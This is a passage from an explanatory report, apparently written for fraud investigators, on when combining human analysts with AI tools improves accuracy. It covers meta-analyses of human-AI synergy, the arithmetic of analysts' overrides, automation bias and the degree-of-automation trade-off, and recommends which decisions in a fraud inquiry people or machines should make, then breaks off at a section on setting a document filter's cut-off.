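*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that each tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. These gave 370 effect sizes, each comparing two of the three arms on one measure of performance. The effect sizes are in Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (spread) of individual scores, with a small correction for sample size. If investigators' scores on a test have a standard deviation of ten points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of five points.

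People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = -0.23, 95% confidence interval -0.39 to -0.07). The combination tended to outperform both when the people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that most of those experiments used older and often simple systems. On average, though, the result has also held for language models. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the figures. By 26 October 2026 they had 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by g = 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70%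 of the people without it.

Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those experiments, the combination did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = -0.35, -0.52 to -0.18). Since the two meta-analyses share almost no studies, their agreement is fairly strong evidence that synergy is hard to achieve and doesn't follow automatically as models improve.

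The average is much weaker evidence about any particular team. In the update, about 94% of the variation among the synergy results reflects real differences between experiments, and the rest is chance. Some combinations achieved synergy, and others did far worse than the average. The average of -0.35 is therefore a poor guide to how an analyst and a machine would perform together on the login alerts.

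Vaccaro and colleagues found more augmentation and more synergy in experiments where people and AI handled different sub-tasks. This is encouraging for a team that has already split its work into separate decisions, but the researchers describe these analyses as exploratory. They tested many features one at a time without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments that divided the labour may simply have used tasks that divide easily.

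There are other reasons for investigators to be careful with the update:

- It probably contains few investigative tasks. The twelve earlier reviews that supplied some of its first studies cover subjects such as education, software, creativity, medicine and productivity, and none covers investigation.
- It excludes simple predictive models. A document filter that learns from reviewers' marks may be closer to the systems in the 2024 analysis.
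- It draws only on published, peer-reviewed experiments, so the models in them are older than the ones a team would buy today.
- The synergy figure rests on 54 experiments. When the researchers removed eight outliers, the shortfall shrank to -0.20, though it did not disappear.

### When an analyst adds accuracy

A little arithmetic shows why good machines are hard to improve on. Suppose the machine is right in 90% of yes-or-no cases, and an analyst reviews every one. The analyst corrects a share *a* of the machine's errors and spoils a share *b* of its right answers. Then:

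Team accuracy = 0.9(1 - *b*) + 0.1*a*

The machine gets 900 of the 1,000 invoices right and 100 wrong, so the analyst adds accuracy only if the share of errors corrected (*a*) is more than nine times the share of right answers spoiled (*b*). An investigator who corrects half of the errors and spoils a tenth of the right answers gains 50 and loses 90, which leaves the team with 860 right, or 86%. If the same investigator spoils only 4% of the right answers, the loss is 36 and the team reaches 91.4%.

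Catching half of a good machine's errors sounds like a fine performance, and in the first case it makes matters worse. There are nine times as many right answers to spoil as errors to correct, and the imbalance grows as the machine improves:

| Machine's accuracy | *a* must exceed *b* by a factor of | If the analyst corrects half the errors, *b* must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 21% |
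| 80% | 4 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 9 | 5.6% |
| 95% | 19 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.5% |

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove a general version of this condition in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* Suppose the machine is more accurate than the human, and the final decision follows their shared answer whenever they agree. Then there is synergy if and only if the machine is wrong in more than half of the cases where the human's answer prevails over the machine's. For a yes-or-no decision, the team can test this by checking whether more than half of all overrides were right. In the first example above, 50 out of 140 were right, or 36%, and in the second, 50 out of 86, or 58%.

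The same paper applies the theory to seven medical studies in which clinicians first gave their own diagnosis, then saw the AI's, then decided. Synergy appeared in three. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians. The researchers call this a dominance trap, in which the machine has a large advantage and the people fail to pick out the cases where it is wrong. Their counts make it possible to calculate *a* and *b* for real decisions. In one study, 12 radiologists classified knee scans with a simulated AI, and in another, 21 endoscopists judged video clips of bowel lesions with a real AI.

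| | Knee scans | Bowel videos |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 76% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 73% |
| Clinicians with AI | 77% | 80% |
| AI's errors that the clinicians corrected (*a*) | 66% | 42% |
| AI's right answers that they spoiled (*b*) | 20% | 5.5% |
| *a* divided by *b* | 3.3 | 7.6 |
| Ratio needed to beat the AI | 4.1 | 2.7 |

The radiologists corrected far more of the AI's errors than the endoscopists did, but their final results were still worse than the AI's alone. In nearly all the cases where the AI was right and their final answer was wrong, they had started with a wrong diagnosis and kept it. This suggests that teaching analysts when to accept the machine's answer may be as useful as teaching them to spot its mistakes.

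Both shares can vary for the same analyst. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* describes an experiment in which people judged whether patients were heading for an emergency. More accurate predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%. When the algorithm was most wrong, their performance collapsed, even though they could see data that contradicted it. So *a* can be lowest on the worst errors, which a single average would hide. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* recommends testing people and AI together on cases where the AI's performance is good, mediocre and poor. The fraud team could do this by deliberately including invoices that the machine misread in its trial.

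The test also needs enough cases. With 1,000 invoices, chance would rarely produce a difference as large as 50 corrections against 90 spoiled answers. With 100 invoices, the same rates give 5 against 9, which could easily happen by chance.

### Why people overrule a machine that is usually right

Automation bias lowers *a*. The calculation shows that the opposite habit, overruling the machine when it is right, can do as much damage. *Why Highly Reliable Decision Support Systems Often Lead to Suboptimal Performance* (Rieger, Onnasch, Roesler and Manzey, 2025) examines this habit. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, written for general readers, cites that paper and lists tasks in which people with AI have done worse than the AI alone. Two of these tasks, checking whether two photographs show the same face and spotting fake online reviews, are close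 to investigative work.

In-Mind gives three explanations. People who are responsible for a decision want to contribute something to it, and agreeing with the machine every time doesn't feel like a contribution. They underestimate how accurate the machine is, even after seeing the figures. They are also more willing to dismiss advice from a machine than the same advice from a person.

All of these difficulties arise because the analyst usually cannot tell which of the machine's answers are wrong. Suppose an investigator knows that the machine is 90% accurate and therefore overrules one answer in ten, chosen at random. Of 1,000 answers, this corrects on average 10 of the 100 errors and spoils 90 of the 900 right answers, so accuracy falls to 82%, compared with 90% if the investigator had accepted every answer.

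People do seem to behave somewhat like this. In *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality*, participants learned that a system was 100%, 90% or 80% reliable, or learned nothing about its reliability. Only those who believed it was perfect followed it systematically, and they took half as long and looked at half as many sources of information. Even a small known error rate led participants to rely on their own, poorer judgement. In every group except the one that believed the system was perfect, people using the system did worse than the system alone.

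*Leaving money on the table* (2025) tested whether people use an aid less efficiently as it becomes more reliable or as the task gets harder. Its 127 participants had to detect a signal with and without an aid. With the aid, they consistently performed worse than they would have by making the best possible use of the same information. According to the paper's subtitle, operators use diagnostic aids less efficiently as the aids become more useful.

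These participants had simple tasks and little at stake. Unlike them, a fraud investigator has a reason to overrule the machine, because she knows things about the case that are not in the machine's data. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in the 1950s, in which a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but the observer knows that he has just broken his leg. Similarly, an investigator who knows that a supplier's warehouse burned down in March should overrule a machine that accepts the supplier's delivery notes for April. The risk is that people treat ordinary cases as exceptions like these, and only a count of right and wrong overrides can show how often they do.

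### Forecasting as a test of intelligence judgement

Nobody has run a large trial comparing analysts, machines and the two together on real intelligence questions. Forecasting contests are the closest substitute with published scores. Their questions are like the one given to the analyst who had six weeks to judge whether President Estrada would lose office, and the contest answers eventually become public.

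Until recently, professional forecasters comfortably beat bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The professionals led by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. The p-value for the summer gap is 0.935, meaning that two equally good teams would finish at least that far apart about 94% of the time.

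The Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and machines, had a similar result. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, changed his mind about his claim a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. On 20 August a bot led the summer Cup and AI systems held five of the top ten places. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) reported that AI systems finished first and second, the first time an AI had won the Cup. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July, reached a similar conclusion on a separate benchmark, although its human forecasts date from 2024.

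An agency can no longer assume that its analysts' probabilities are better than a machine's, but it also can't assume that every machine is good enough. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points per question, and four of the ten professionals each beat every bot.

These contests compare people with machines but don't test the two together, so they cannot show whether an analyst working with a good bot would beat either alone. There is some reason to hope so. In one of the medical studies, orthopaedists reading spinal X-rays were right 79% of the time and the AI 78%, and together they reached 88%. Two equally skilled forecasters can correct each other when they make different mistakes. But that study had only seven doctors and twelve images, and people and bots who read the same news may well make the same mistakes.

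The contests also test only part of an analyst's work. Someone else writes the question and defines exactly what counts as yes, and nobody plants false documents for the forecasters to find. The analyst working on Estrada also had to decide which of 125 people mattered and explain why.

### The argument for removing the analyst

Taken together, these findings support an argument that many investigators will dislike:

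1. For some decisions, the machine alone is right more often than the analyst alone.
2. When the analyst reviews the machine's answers to those decisions, the result is usually worse than the machine's own.
3. Wrong answers do harm. They leave fraud undetected and put innocent people under suspicion.
4. So for those decisions, the team should take the analyst out.

In-Mind replies that removing people would hold performance at the machine's level and give up the chance of synergy, and that it would also be impractical and often unethical. The point about synergy is weak on its own. A team that keeps losing four points of accuracy needs some evidence that it can do better, because the mere possibility doesn't help the people it wrongly accuses. The argument for removing people is sound where its assumptions hold, but it makes four that are easy to miss, and investigations put all of them in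 doubt.

The trial assumes that there is a known right answer. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that every measure of synergy depends on one, so it can summarise past cases but cannot tell an analyst whom to believe in the present case. Several decisions on the fraud team's list, such as which hypotheses to pursue, have no known right answer. For others, the trial would treat earlier investigators' decisions as the right answers. If they had marked the email about the house sale as irrelevant, the trial would count a machine that dismissed it as correct. If an investigator then overruled the machine and put the email in the file, the trial would record that the investigator had changed a right answer to a wrong one.

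The trial cases also have to resemble the real ones. Suppose half of the invoices in the trial were false, and the machine correctly classified 90% of each kind. In live use, only one invoice in a hundred is false. Out of 10,000 invoices, the machine catches 90 of the 100 false ones and also flags 990 genuine ones. It is still 90% accurate, but eleven out of twelve flags are wrong, and stopping payment on every flag would drive suppliers away. Ferrario and colleagues also note that nobody knows much about how stable trial results are once the machine is updated or its users learn from experience, so a team should repeat the trial after either change.

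An accuracy of 90% is an average over past cases, and fraudsters can change their methods to exploit the machine's errors. Suppose most of its errors in the trial involved invoices for consultancy, which leave no delivery note. If the supplier's owner notices that these always get paid, every false invoice from then on will be for consultancy. The machine would miss nearly all of them, while its accuracy on the old cases stayed at 90%. Fraudsters deceive investigators too, but a trick that works on a machine will keep working until somebody changes the system. Medical trials, which supply much of the evidence about AI and experts, don't have this problem because tumours don't change to avoid detection.

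The last assumption is that accuracy is the only aim. Suppose the machine makes 100 errors: 60 false invoices missed and 40 false accusations, in which it wrongly flagged honest suppliers. Investigators who review its work make 140 errors, of which 130 are missed invoices and 10 are false accusations. They are less accurate than the machine but still the better choice if a false accusation is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a missed invoice. The team may also need someone who can answer for the decision, and the law may require a person's meaningful involvement. That requirement is hard to reconcile with the aim of accuracy, because a reviewer who rarely disagrees with a very accurate machine may be doing the best possible job and yet appear to approve its results without checking them.

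Not all the aims other than accuracy favour using an analyst. Ferrario and colleagues argue that any gain from combining people and machines should be weighed against the resources it takes. The careful investigator in the earlier example raised accuracy from 90% to 91.4%, or 14 more right answers in 1,000. Reviewing 1,000 invoices at three minutes each takes 50 hours, which is more than three and a half hours for each extra right answer. That much time is justified when deciding whether to suspend somebody, but not when checking whether two invoices are duplicates.

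Some investigative decisions pass all four tests, or come close. Matching payments to purchase orders has a right answer that anyone can look up, next month's cases will resemble last month's, and a mistake is easy to reverse. A fraudster could try to exploit the matching, but would need a forged order that investigators could find later. If a three-arm trial shows that people make the matching worse, the team should stop reviewing every match. This argument doesn't apply to choosing hypotheses, where there are no known right answers to check against, and it applies only weakly to rating a witness who may be lying.

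For decisions in between, the analyst can review only the cases in which the machine reports the least confidence. The careless investigator corrected half of the errors, spoiled a tenth of the right answers and brought accuracy down to 86%. Suppose that half of the machine's 100 errors are among the 200 invoices with the lowest confidence. If the investigator reviews only those 200, at the same rates, 25 errors become right answers and 15 right answers become errors. Accuracy rises to 91%, and the investigator reviews only a fifth of the invoices. The machine is only 75% accurate on these 200, so *a* needs to be only slightly more than three times *b* for the review to improve accuracy.

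This depends on the machine's confidence being lower when it is wrong, and the most accurate machine may not be the best at that. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) derives a formula for the accuracy of a person who accepts the machine's answer only when its confidence is high enough. The paper measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

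If a person is right 75% of the time, the formula gives a combined accuracy of about 89% with a machine that is 80% accurate and scores 0.9 on this measure. With a machine that is 85% accurate but scores only 0.6, it gives about 85%, so the person adds almost nothing. The formula assumes that the person knows exactly when to switch, which real analysts don't. But in an experiment with 110 people who judged the most common colour among moving dots, better-placed confidence did improve their decisions. A team comparing two products should therefore ask each vendor for the confidence scores from the trial as well as the number of right answers.

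## Choosing the degree of automation for each stage

A three-arm trial mostly measures how the system performs under ordinary conditions. A team also has to consider how its investigators will cope when the system breaks down or starts making errors. The design that normally saves the most time may leave investigators least able to take over when it fails, so the right degree of automation depends on how often failures happen and how much harm they do.

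### The trade-off in 18 experiments

Human factors researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because the taller the tree, the harder it falls. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues predict that a higher degree of automation (the "DOA" of the title) makes the work easier and helps people and machine perform better together, as long as the machine works properly. When it fails, their performance would suffer more than with less automation.

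The main evidence is a meta-analysis that three of these four researchers published with another colleague in 2014. It pooled 18 experiments, in fields such as aviation and process control, that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Within each experiment, the researchers ranked the designs from least to most automated, starting with manual work. A design ranked higher if the machine had more authority within a stage or took on later stages. They then ranked the designs by their results, treating two as tied unless the difference was statistically significant, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means that the more automated design always had the higher result, -1 that it always had the lower one, and 0 that there was no consistent relation.

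| Measure | Experiments | Average rank correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the machine breaks down | 9 | -0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | -0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | -0.29 |

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening in the task and what the machine is doing. The benefit in routine work is the clearest of the four results. The others are less consistent. After a breakdown, performance was worse with more automation in five experiments, about the same in three and better in one. Because the method uses only ranks, the correlations show how regularly a result rose or fell, but not by how much. A team therefore cannot use them to predict how many extra mistakes its investigators will make.

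The meta-analysis did not find what some earlier researchers had hoped for, a medium degree of automation that would bring most of the benefit while keeping people alert. Each step up seemed to add some benefit and some risk, but the trade-off became much worse when the machine moved from analysing information to selecting actions. In the six experiments that crossed that boundary, the degree of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and -0.90 with performance after a breakdown.

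That last figure rests on very little evidence. Judging by the results listed for each experiment, only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, with correlations of -0.82 and -1. The proposed explanation is more persuasive than the figure. People who choose each action themselves have to keep track of the situation, and they lose that reason to pay attention when the machine chooses for them.

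A flight experiment with a weapon system fits this explanation. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when the computer found and identified the target but left them to release the weapon than under full automation. The meta-analysis similarly recommends that people who may have to take over manually keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions.

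### Where a document filter falls

By this reasoning, a filter on the fraud team's documents should be fairly safe, because it belongs to the first stage, acquiring information, well short of the boundary. But there are several reasons to doubt that the finding carries over.

In an investigation, the next action is very often to read something. A filter that holds back 950,000 of a million documents determines which ones the team will read, so it partly automates the choice of action. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* (2025) that designers who mean to support a person's decision often unintentionally automate the process of reaching it, which may leave the person as a passive supervisor.

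The ranking of designs also fails when an early-stage tool, such as a filter, has much more authority than a late-stage one, such as a tool that suggests whom to interview next. The meta-analysis provides no way to tell which is more automated, and none of its 18 experiments compared such designs, so a manager can't use it to justify choosing the filter because it is "only stage one".

The experiments also used a different kind of failure. In the nine that measured performance after a breakdown, the machine stopped and people had to do its task by hand, as the fraud team would if its document system went down for a week. But a filter that wrongly discards the email about the house sale keeps running, and the investigators carry on unaware. The meta-analysis counted such errors, where people followed wrong output or missed something the machine had failed to flag, under situation awareness.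 The evidence on situation awareness is mixed, with a loss in five experiments, no effect in four and a gain in two.

Pilots and plant operators also have instruments that show when an aircraft drifts off its altitude or a tank overheats, whereas a filter's mistakes stay hidden. So although the experiments give some reason to expect that a fraud team that lets the machine pick its next steps will be slow to take over when it has to, they give no reason to think a filter is harmless.

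### Whether the trade-off holds for experts

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear control rooms, doubt that the trade-off applies to skilled people doing complex work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Those four showed no consistent pattern. Only one of them, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no relation between that performance and the degree of automation. The prediction therefore remains largely untested on experts rather than refuted. One of the four experiments had six participants and another had three for each design, so they could easily have missed a real effect.

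Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested eight licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews used a computer system that helped them through their operating procedures, and they worked once by hand and once at each of three degrees of automation. In every scenario a relief valve stuck open, and the crew had to notice this and close another valve to isolate it. More automation did not make the crews worse at handling the fault, nor did it reduce their workload. Their situation awareness rose with more automation, contrary to the prediction.

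Wickens and his co-authors raised five objections:

- The valve failed, but the computer system that was helping the crews did not. The lumberjack effect concerns failures of the helper.
- The awareness test asked which readings had been important. Crews could answer from general knowledge of the plant, without having known what the readings were at the time.
- The crews themselves said that they felt more out of the loop as automation increased.
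- Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference.
- The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine and failure.

In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning responded by adding data from two further scenarios, which gave them a better chance of detecting an effect. They again found no significant difference in response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). This largely answers the complaint about numbers, but the objection about the valve is harder to settle. Jamieson and Skraaning maintain that real automation often goes wrong because something it depends on has failed. In their experiment, the stuck valve prevented the procedure system from going on to its next step. But Wickens and colleagues also had in mind a system that suggests the wrong steps, which is harder to notice than one that halts. They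 conclude that whether the effect applies to real work remains an open issue.

The two sides seem to be describing different kinds of failure. Suppose the bank has left three weeks of transactions out of the records it gave the fraud team, and the search tool is working normally. More automation may well help the investigators notice the gap, and it did no harm to the crews with the stuck valve in the nuclear experiment. But if the tool itself has merged two suppliers into one, that experiment is no reassurance. A cautious team would assume that the trade-off exists for the tool's own errors, but would not trust any estimate of its size.

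Researchers also disagree about whether levels of automation are a useful idea. David Kaber, who ran some of the early experiments, published a critique in 2018. In Jamieson and Skraaning's account, Kaber finds the results of individual experiments inconsistent and suspects that models of how one person processes information describe complex work badly. But he wants to keep the levels and refine them, because they are convenient and designers have nothing better. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that an idea that has produced unreliable predictions for 65 years shouldn't be kept for further refinement. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) describe how they lost confidence in the idea over a series of control-room studies that began in 1997.

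Practitioners also disagree about whether levels of automation are useful. Several airlines began with a strict hierarchy of levels for the cockpit but gave it up because pilots combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in ways that don't fit a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody did. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) still proposes them as part of a shared language for design teams.

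The airlines' experience suggests assigning one of the ten levels of automation to each decision in the fraud system, because a single level for the whole system would be as uninformative as a single level for a cockpit. Used this way, the levels are still a convenient way to record whether the analyst or the system makes the final decision.

### High automation with high control

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that good design can combine high automation with high human control. He treats the two as separate scales and rejects the trade-off that the ten levels appear to imply, in which the person loses whatever authority the machine gains. A modern camera, for example, sets focus and exposure by itself, while the photographer still decides what to photograph.

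He makes exceptions for extreme cases. An airbag needs high automation and almost no human control, because nobody has time to intervene. Playing the piano needs the reverse, because the point is to do it oneself. For complex and poorly understood tasks, he recommends high levels of both. Investigation is surely such a task, so his recommendation is worth testing on a search tool.

Say the fraud team wants every email about the director. There are 900, but many use a nickname, initials or a misspelling. Compare three tools, with invented numbers:

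- **Keyword search.** The investigator types the director's surname and gets 300 of the 900 emails. She controls every term, but she has no practical way of reaching the other 600.
- **Closed AI search.** The tool interprets the request and returns the 50 emails it scores highest. It does not show the terms it used or how many other emails came close.
- **Open AI search.** The tool adds twelve variants of the name and finds 850 of the 900, along with 400 irrelevant emails. It lists the variants with a count for each. The investigator sees that one nickname also belongs to a canteen supplier, strikes it out and removes 350 of the irrelevant emails in two minutes.

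The open tool is far more automated than keyword search, and it also gives the investigator more power to look where she chooses. To that extent Shneiderman is right, but the closed tool shows that the extra control comes from the design rather than from the AI itself. A set of NASA slides on automation similarly notes that transparency can reduce the problems caused when a high degree of automation fails.

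The claim that a tool can combine high automation with high control is weaker for any single decision. Either the investigator or the machine must make the final decision on whether a given email goes unread. The open tool combines high automation with high control because the machine makes thousands of small decisions about individual emails, while the investigator makes a few large ones about which names matter. A team can therefore have both automation and control if it has worked out which decisions guide the others.

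An investigator also needs time to use this control. If the tool adds 400 variants instead of twelve, or she has forty searches to run in a morning, she will accept the list as it stands, and the open tool will work much like the closed one.

Shneiderman supports his argument with examples, not experiments. *Automation in Human-Machine Networks* (Følstad, Engen and colleagues, 2017) adds interviews from air traffic management, crisis management and crowd evacuation, though these did not measure performance. A researcher on the air traffic project described handing smaller decisions to the machine so that people could concentrate on tactical and strategic ones. Users of the crisis system wanted it to fetch relevant action plans automatically, as long as they could stop it and improvise. But someone else may decide how people use the attention that automation frees. One interviewee on the evacuation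 project said that an owner who wanted to cut costs could have each staff member watch five times as many cameras.

### Working out a choice

A rough calculation can settle some of these choices, or at least show what they depend on. Suppose the fraud team must decide each month which suspicious payments to pursue. In design A, the machine groups the payments and the investigators choose among the groups, which takes 40 hours. In design B, the machine selects the payments and the investigators approve its list, which takes 10 hours.

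Now suppose that the machine fails one month by merging two suppliers. The investigators using design A have been studying the groups, so they notice early and spend 200 hours putting things right. With design B they build on the bad list for weeks, and the repair takes 1,000 hours. If *p* is the probability of a failure in any month, the expected hours are:

- Design A = 40 + 200*p*
- Design B = 10 + 1,000*p*

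The two designs take the same number of hours when 30 = 800*p*, so the break-even probability is 3.75%, or about one month in 27. If failures are rarer than that, design B takes less time. It takes 20 hours a month at a 1% failure probability, compared with 42 for the other design, and 110 hours at 10%, compared with 60.

Few teams will know whether their own figure is above or below 3.75%. To be 95% confident that it is below, a team would need about 79 consecutive months, or more than six years, without a failure. It would do better to take many batches of old payments, add some kinds of trickery that the old cases don't contain, run the machine on them and count the failures.

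The result also depends on how much damage a failure does. If a bad list leads the company to accuse an innocent employee, and the team puts the damage at the equivalent of 5,000 hours, the break-even falls to about 0.6%. It also falls if design B fails more often than design A, which is likely, because the machine does more. If design B failed twice as often as design A, it would be worth choosing only when design A failed in fewer than 1.7% of months.

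By the same arithmetic, an intermediate design can be the best choice only if its share of the reduction in harm is larger than its share of the extra monthly work. A design that takes 25 hours a month, halfway between the other two, has the lowest expected total hours at some failure probability *p* only if a failure adds fewer than 600 hours, the halfway point between 200 and 1,000. If a failure adds 300 hours, the design has the lowest total of the three when *p* is between about 2% and 15%. If a failure adds 700 hours, it never has the lowest total.

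The disputed boundary between analysis and action selection may be most useful as a place to stop automating. If most of the harm comes when the machine starts selecting actions, a design that automates analysis heavily but leaves the choice of action to people would keep much of the saved effort and avoid most of the harm. The experiments make this plausible, and a team can test it by deliberately making its own tool fail and timing the recovery.

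The calculation assumes that someone eventually discovers the failure and repairs it, so it leaves out the harm from a failure that goes undiscovered. If nobody ever notices that the director took part in the fraud, no hours are spent on repair, and design B looks better than it is.

### Changing the degree during the work

So far the team has had to choose one degree of automation and keep it. With adaptive automation, the degree changes as the work goes on. Either the machine or the person may change it. When the person does, researchers often call the system adaptable.

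Choosing the design for each batch could save many hours. Suppose that four-fifths of the monthly batches contain ordinary invoices, with a 1% chance of failure, and the rest contain consultancy and offshore payments, with a 15% chance. The average chance of failure is 3.8%, close to the break-even point, so design A takes an average of 47.6 hours a month and design B takes 48. If the team uses design B for the ordinary batches and design A for the difficult ones, the average falls to 30 hours. This saving depends entirely on telling the two kinds of batch apart, since assigning the same number of batches to each design at random would save nothing.

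Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies that compared adaptive automation with a fixed degree of automation or with manual work. On average, adaptive automation improved performance (g = 0.35), the handling of failures and related safety measures (0.30), and workload (0.50). These figures deserve little weight because the paper rounds its numbers, has no table of the studies, and reports three confidence intervals of exactly the same width, which is odd when different sets of studies measured each outcome. Some of the comparisons were also with manual work, so part of the gain may come from having any automation at all.

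Johnson describes work by Sauer and colleagues in which people under high stress used more active strategies and felt more confident when they could change the degree of automation themselves. When the machine took over because their performance had dropped, they sometimes reported more fatigue and anxiety. Across the 35 studies, changing the degree in response to the person's state, such as high workload, had the largest benefits, and changing it in response to poor performance had the smallest and least consistent.

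Automation also has to help with the part of the job that is hard. In one experiment, sixty students operated a simulated ground robot, watching its video for armed people while tracking changes on a map. One group heard a sound at each map change, and the other had the driving automated. When this help came on only in busy periods, it reduced workload for the group with the sound but increased it for the group with automatic driving, because watching was the hard part of the job and driving was easy. Similarly, a fraud team that has fallen behind on reading will gain little from a machine that formats its reports.

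For investigators, each possible trigger has a particular weakness:

- **Workload.** When 300 login alerts are waiting, the machine starts closing the ones that look harmless. An intruder who knows this can set off hundreds of false alerts and slip through while the machine is being lenient. A long queue is a good reason for the machine to group and summarise more, but a poor reason to let it close more.
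- **Stakes.** Alerts about an administrator's account always go to a person. This is easy to explain and hard for an intruder to influence, but somebody has to judge the stakes beforehand, and an ordinary account may turn out to matter.
- **Machine confidence.** The machine handles what it is sure about and passes on the rest, but a deceptive document may be designed to look routine.

A team should consider stakes first, since they depend least on the machine or the intruder. It could then use confidence to sort the low-stakes items, and use workload only to decide how much help people get with the items they keep. Whatever the trigger, the screen should show that the degree of automation has changed and why, and the analyst should be able to change it back quickly. Johnson reports that people sometimes mistook unexplained switches for malfunctions.

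### Recommended degrees for the fraud case

The numbers in the table refer to the ten levels, from 1, where the person does everything, to 10, where the computer acts without involving the person.

| Stage | Work | Level | How it works | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Copying authorised mailboxes and converting scans | 7 | The machine does it and reports every file it could not read | People can check totals against the company's records |
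| Acquiring information | Setting the filter's cut-off | 5 | The machine proposes a cut-off and applies it once the lead investigator approves | One setting decides what the team will never read |
| Analysing information | Labelling documents as relevant | 7 | The machine labels everything and keeps each document open | Large saving, and a reviewer can correct a label in about a minute |
| Analysing information | Linking names and accounts | 4 | The machine suggests a link and an investigator confirms it | Later findings build on a false link |
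| Choosing an action | Adding hypotheses | 2 | The machine lists as many as it can and removes none | A dropped hypothesis ends the search for its evidence |
| Choosing an action | Picking the next step | 3 | The machine offers a few options and an investigator chooses | Choosing keeps the investigators ready to take over |
| Carrying out the action | Holding a payment to a supplier | 5 | The machine places the hold after a manager approves | Reversible, but most flags will be false when fraud is rare |
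| Carrying out the action | Suspending an employee | 1 | A named executive decides and acts | Often irreversible, and the law may require it |

Setting the filter's cut-off gets the same degree of automation as holding a payment, although it comes much earlier, because both can do serious harm and a person can approve either in a few minutes. The degree of automation therefore doesn't fall steadily from the first stage to the last. Once the lead investigator has approved the cut-off, the machine can apply it to a million documents without further approval.

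Except for the cut-off, these levels can stay fixed throughout the inquiry. When the team adds a suspect and the machine scores the documents again, the approval of the old cut-off should lapse, and the lead investigator should have to approve a new one. This change will not surprise the investigators, because they trigger it themselves by adding the suspect.

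## Setting the filter and measuring what it discards

Before approving a cut-off, the lead investigator needs to know roughly how many relevant documents the filter will discard. The team can only estimate this by reading a sample of the discarded documents, and the estimate is usually less precise than people expect. The likely mistakes depend on how the team built the filter.

### Three ways to build a filter

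The simplest filter is a keyword rule. The fraud team might pass every document that contains the supplier's name or has the manager's name within ten words of "invoice". Anyone can read the rule and see why a document passed. But people describe the same thing in different words, and nothing warns a searcher about the words they didn't think of. In 1985, David Blair and M. E. Maron tested experienced legal staff on a collection the staff knew well. The searchers believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents but had found about 20%, according to Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*.

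A trained classifier works from the analysts' own labels. Reviewers mark some documents as relevant or not, and the software works out which patterns of words separate the two groups. It then gives every other document a score, often from 1 to 100. Ahmadia and colleagues describe two ways to train one:

- **Simple learning.** The team labels a training set and tests the classifier on a separate set of labelled documents. It adds training documents until the results stop improving. The scores then stay fixed, and reviewers read everything above a cut-off.
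- **Continuous learning.** Reviewers start reading at once. The software retrains on their labels as they go, and keeps moving the highest-scoring unread documents to the front of the queue. The discard pile is whatever remains when the reviewers stop.

A language model can filter documents without training labels. The team writes instructions describing what counts as relevant, as it would for a new reviewer, and the model classifies each document and generates an explanation. Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for the review software company Relativity, recommend refining the instructions on a small, varied set of documents, then testing them on about 1,000 random documents before running them on the whole collection. Whoever writes the instructions should not see the test documents. The team should repeat the test if the instructions, the model or the collection changes.

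They add that 1,000 documents are enough only if a fair share of the collection is relevant. In the fraud inquiry, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten relevant documents. If the model found nine of them, its true recall could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

### Moving the cut-off

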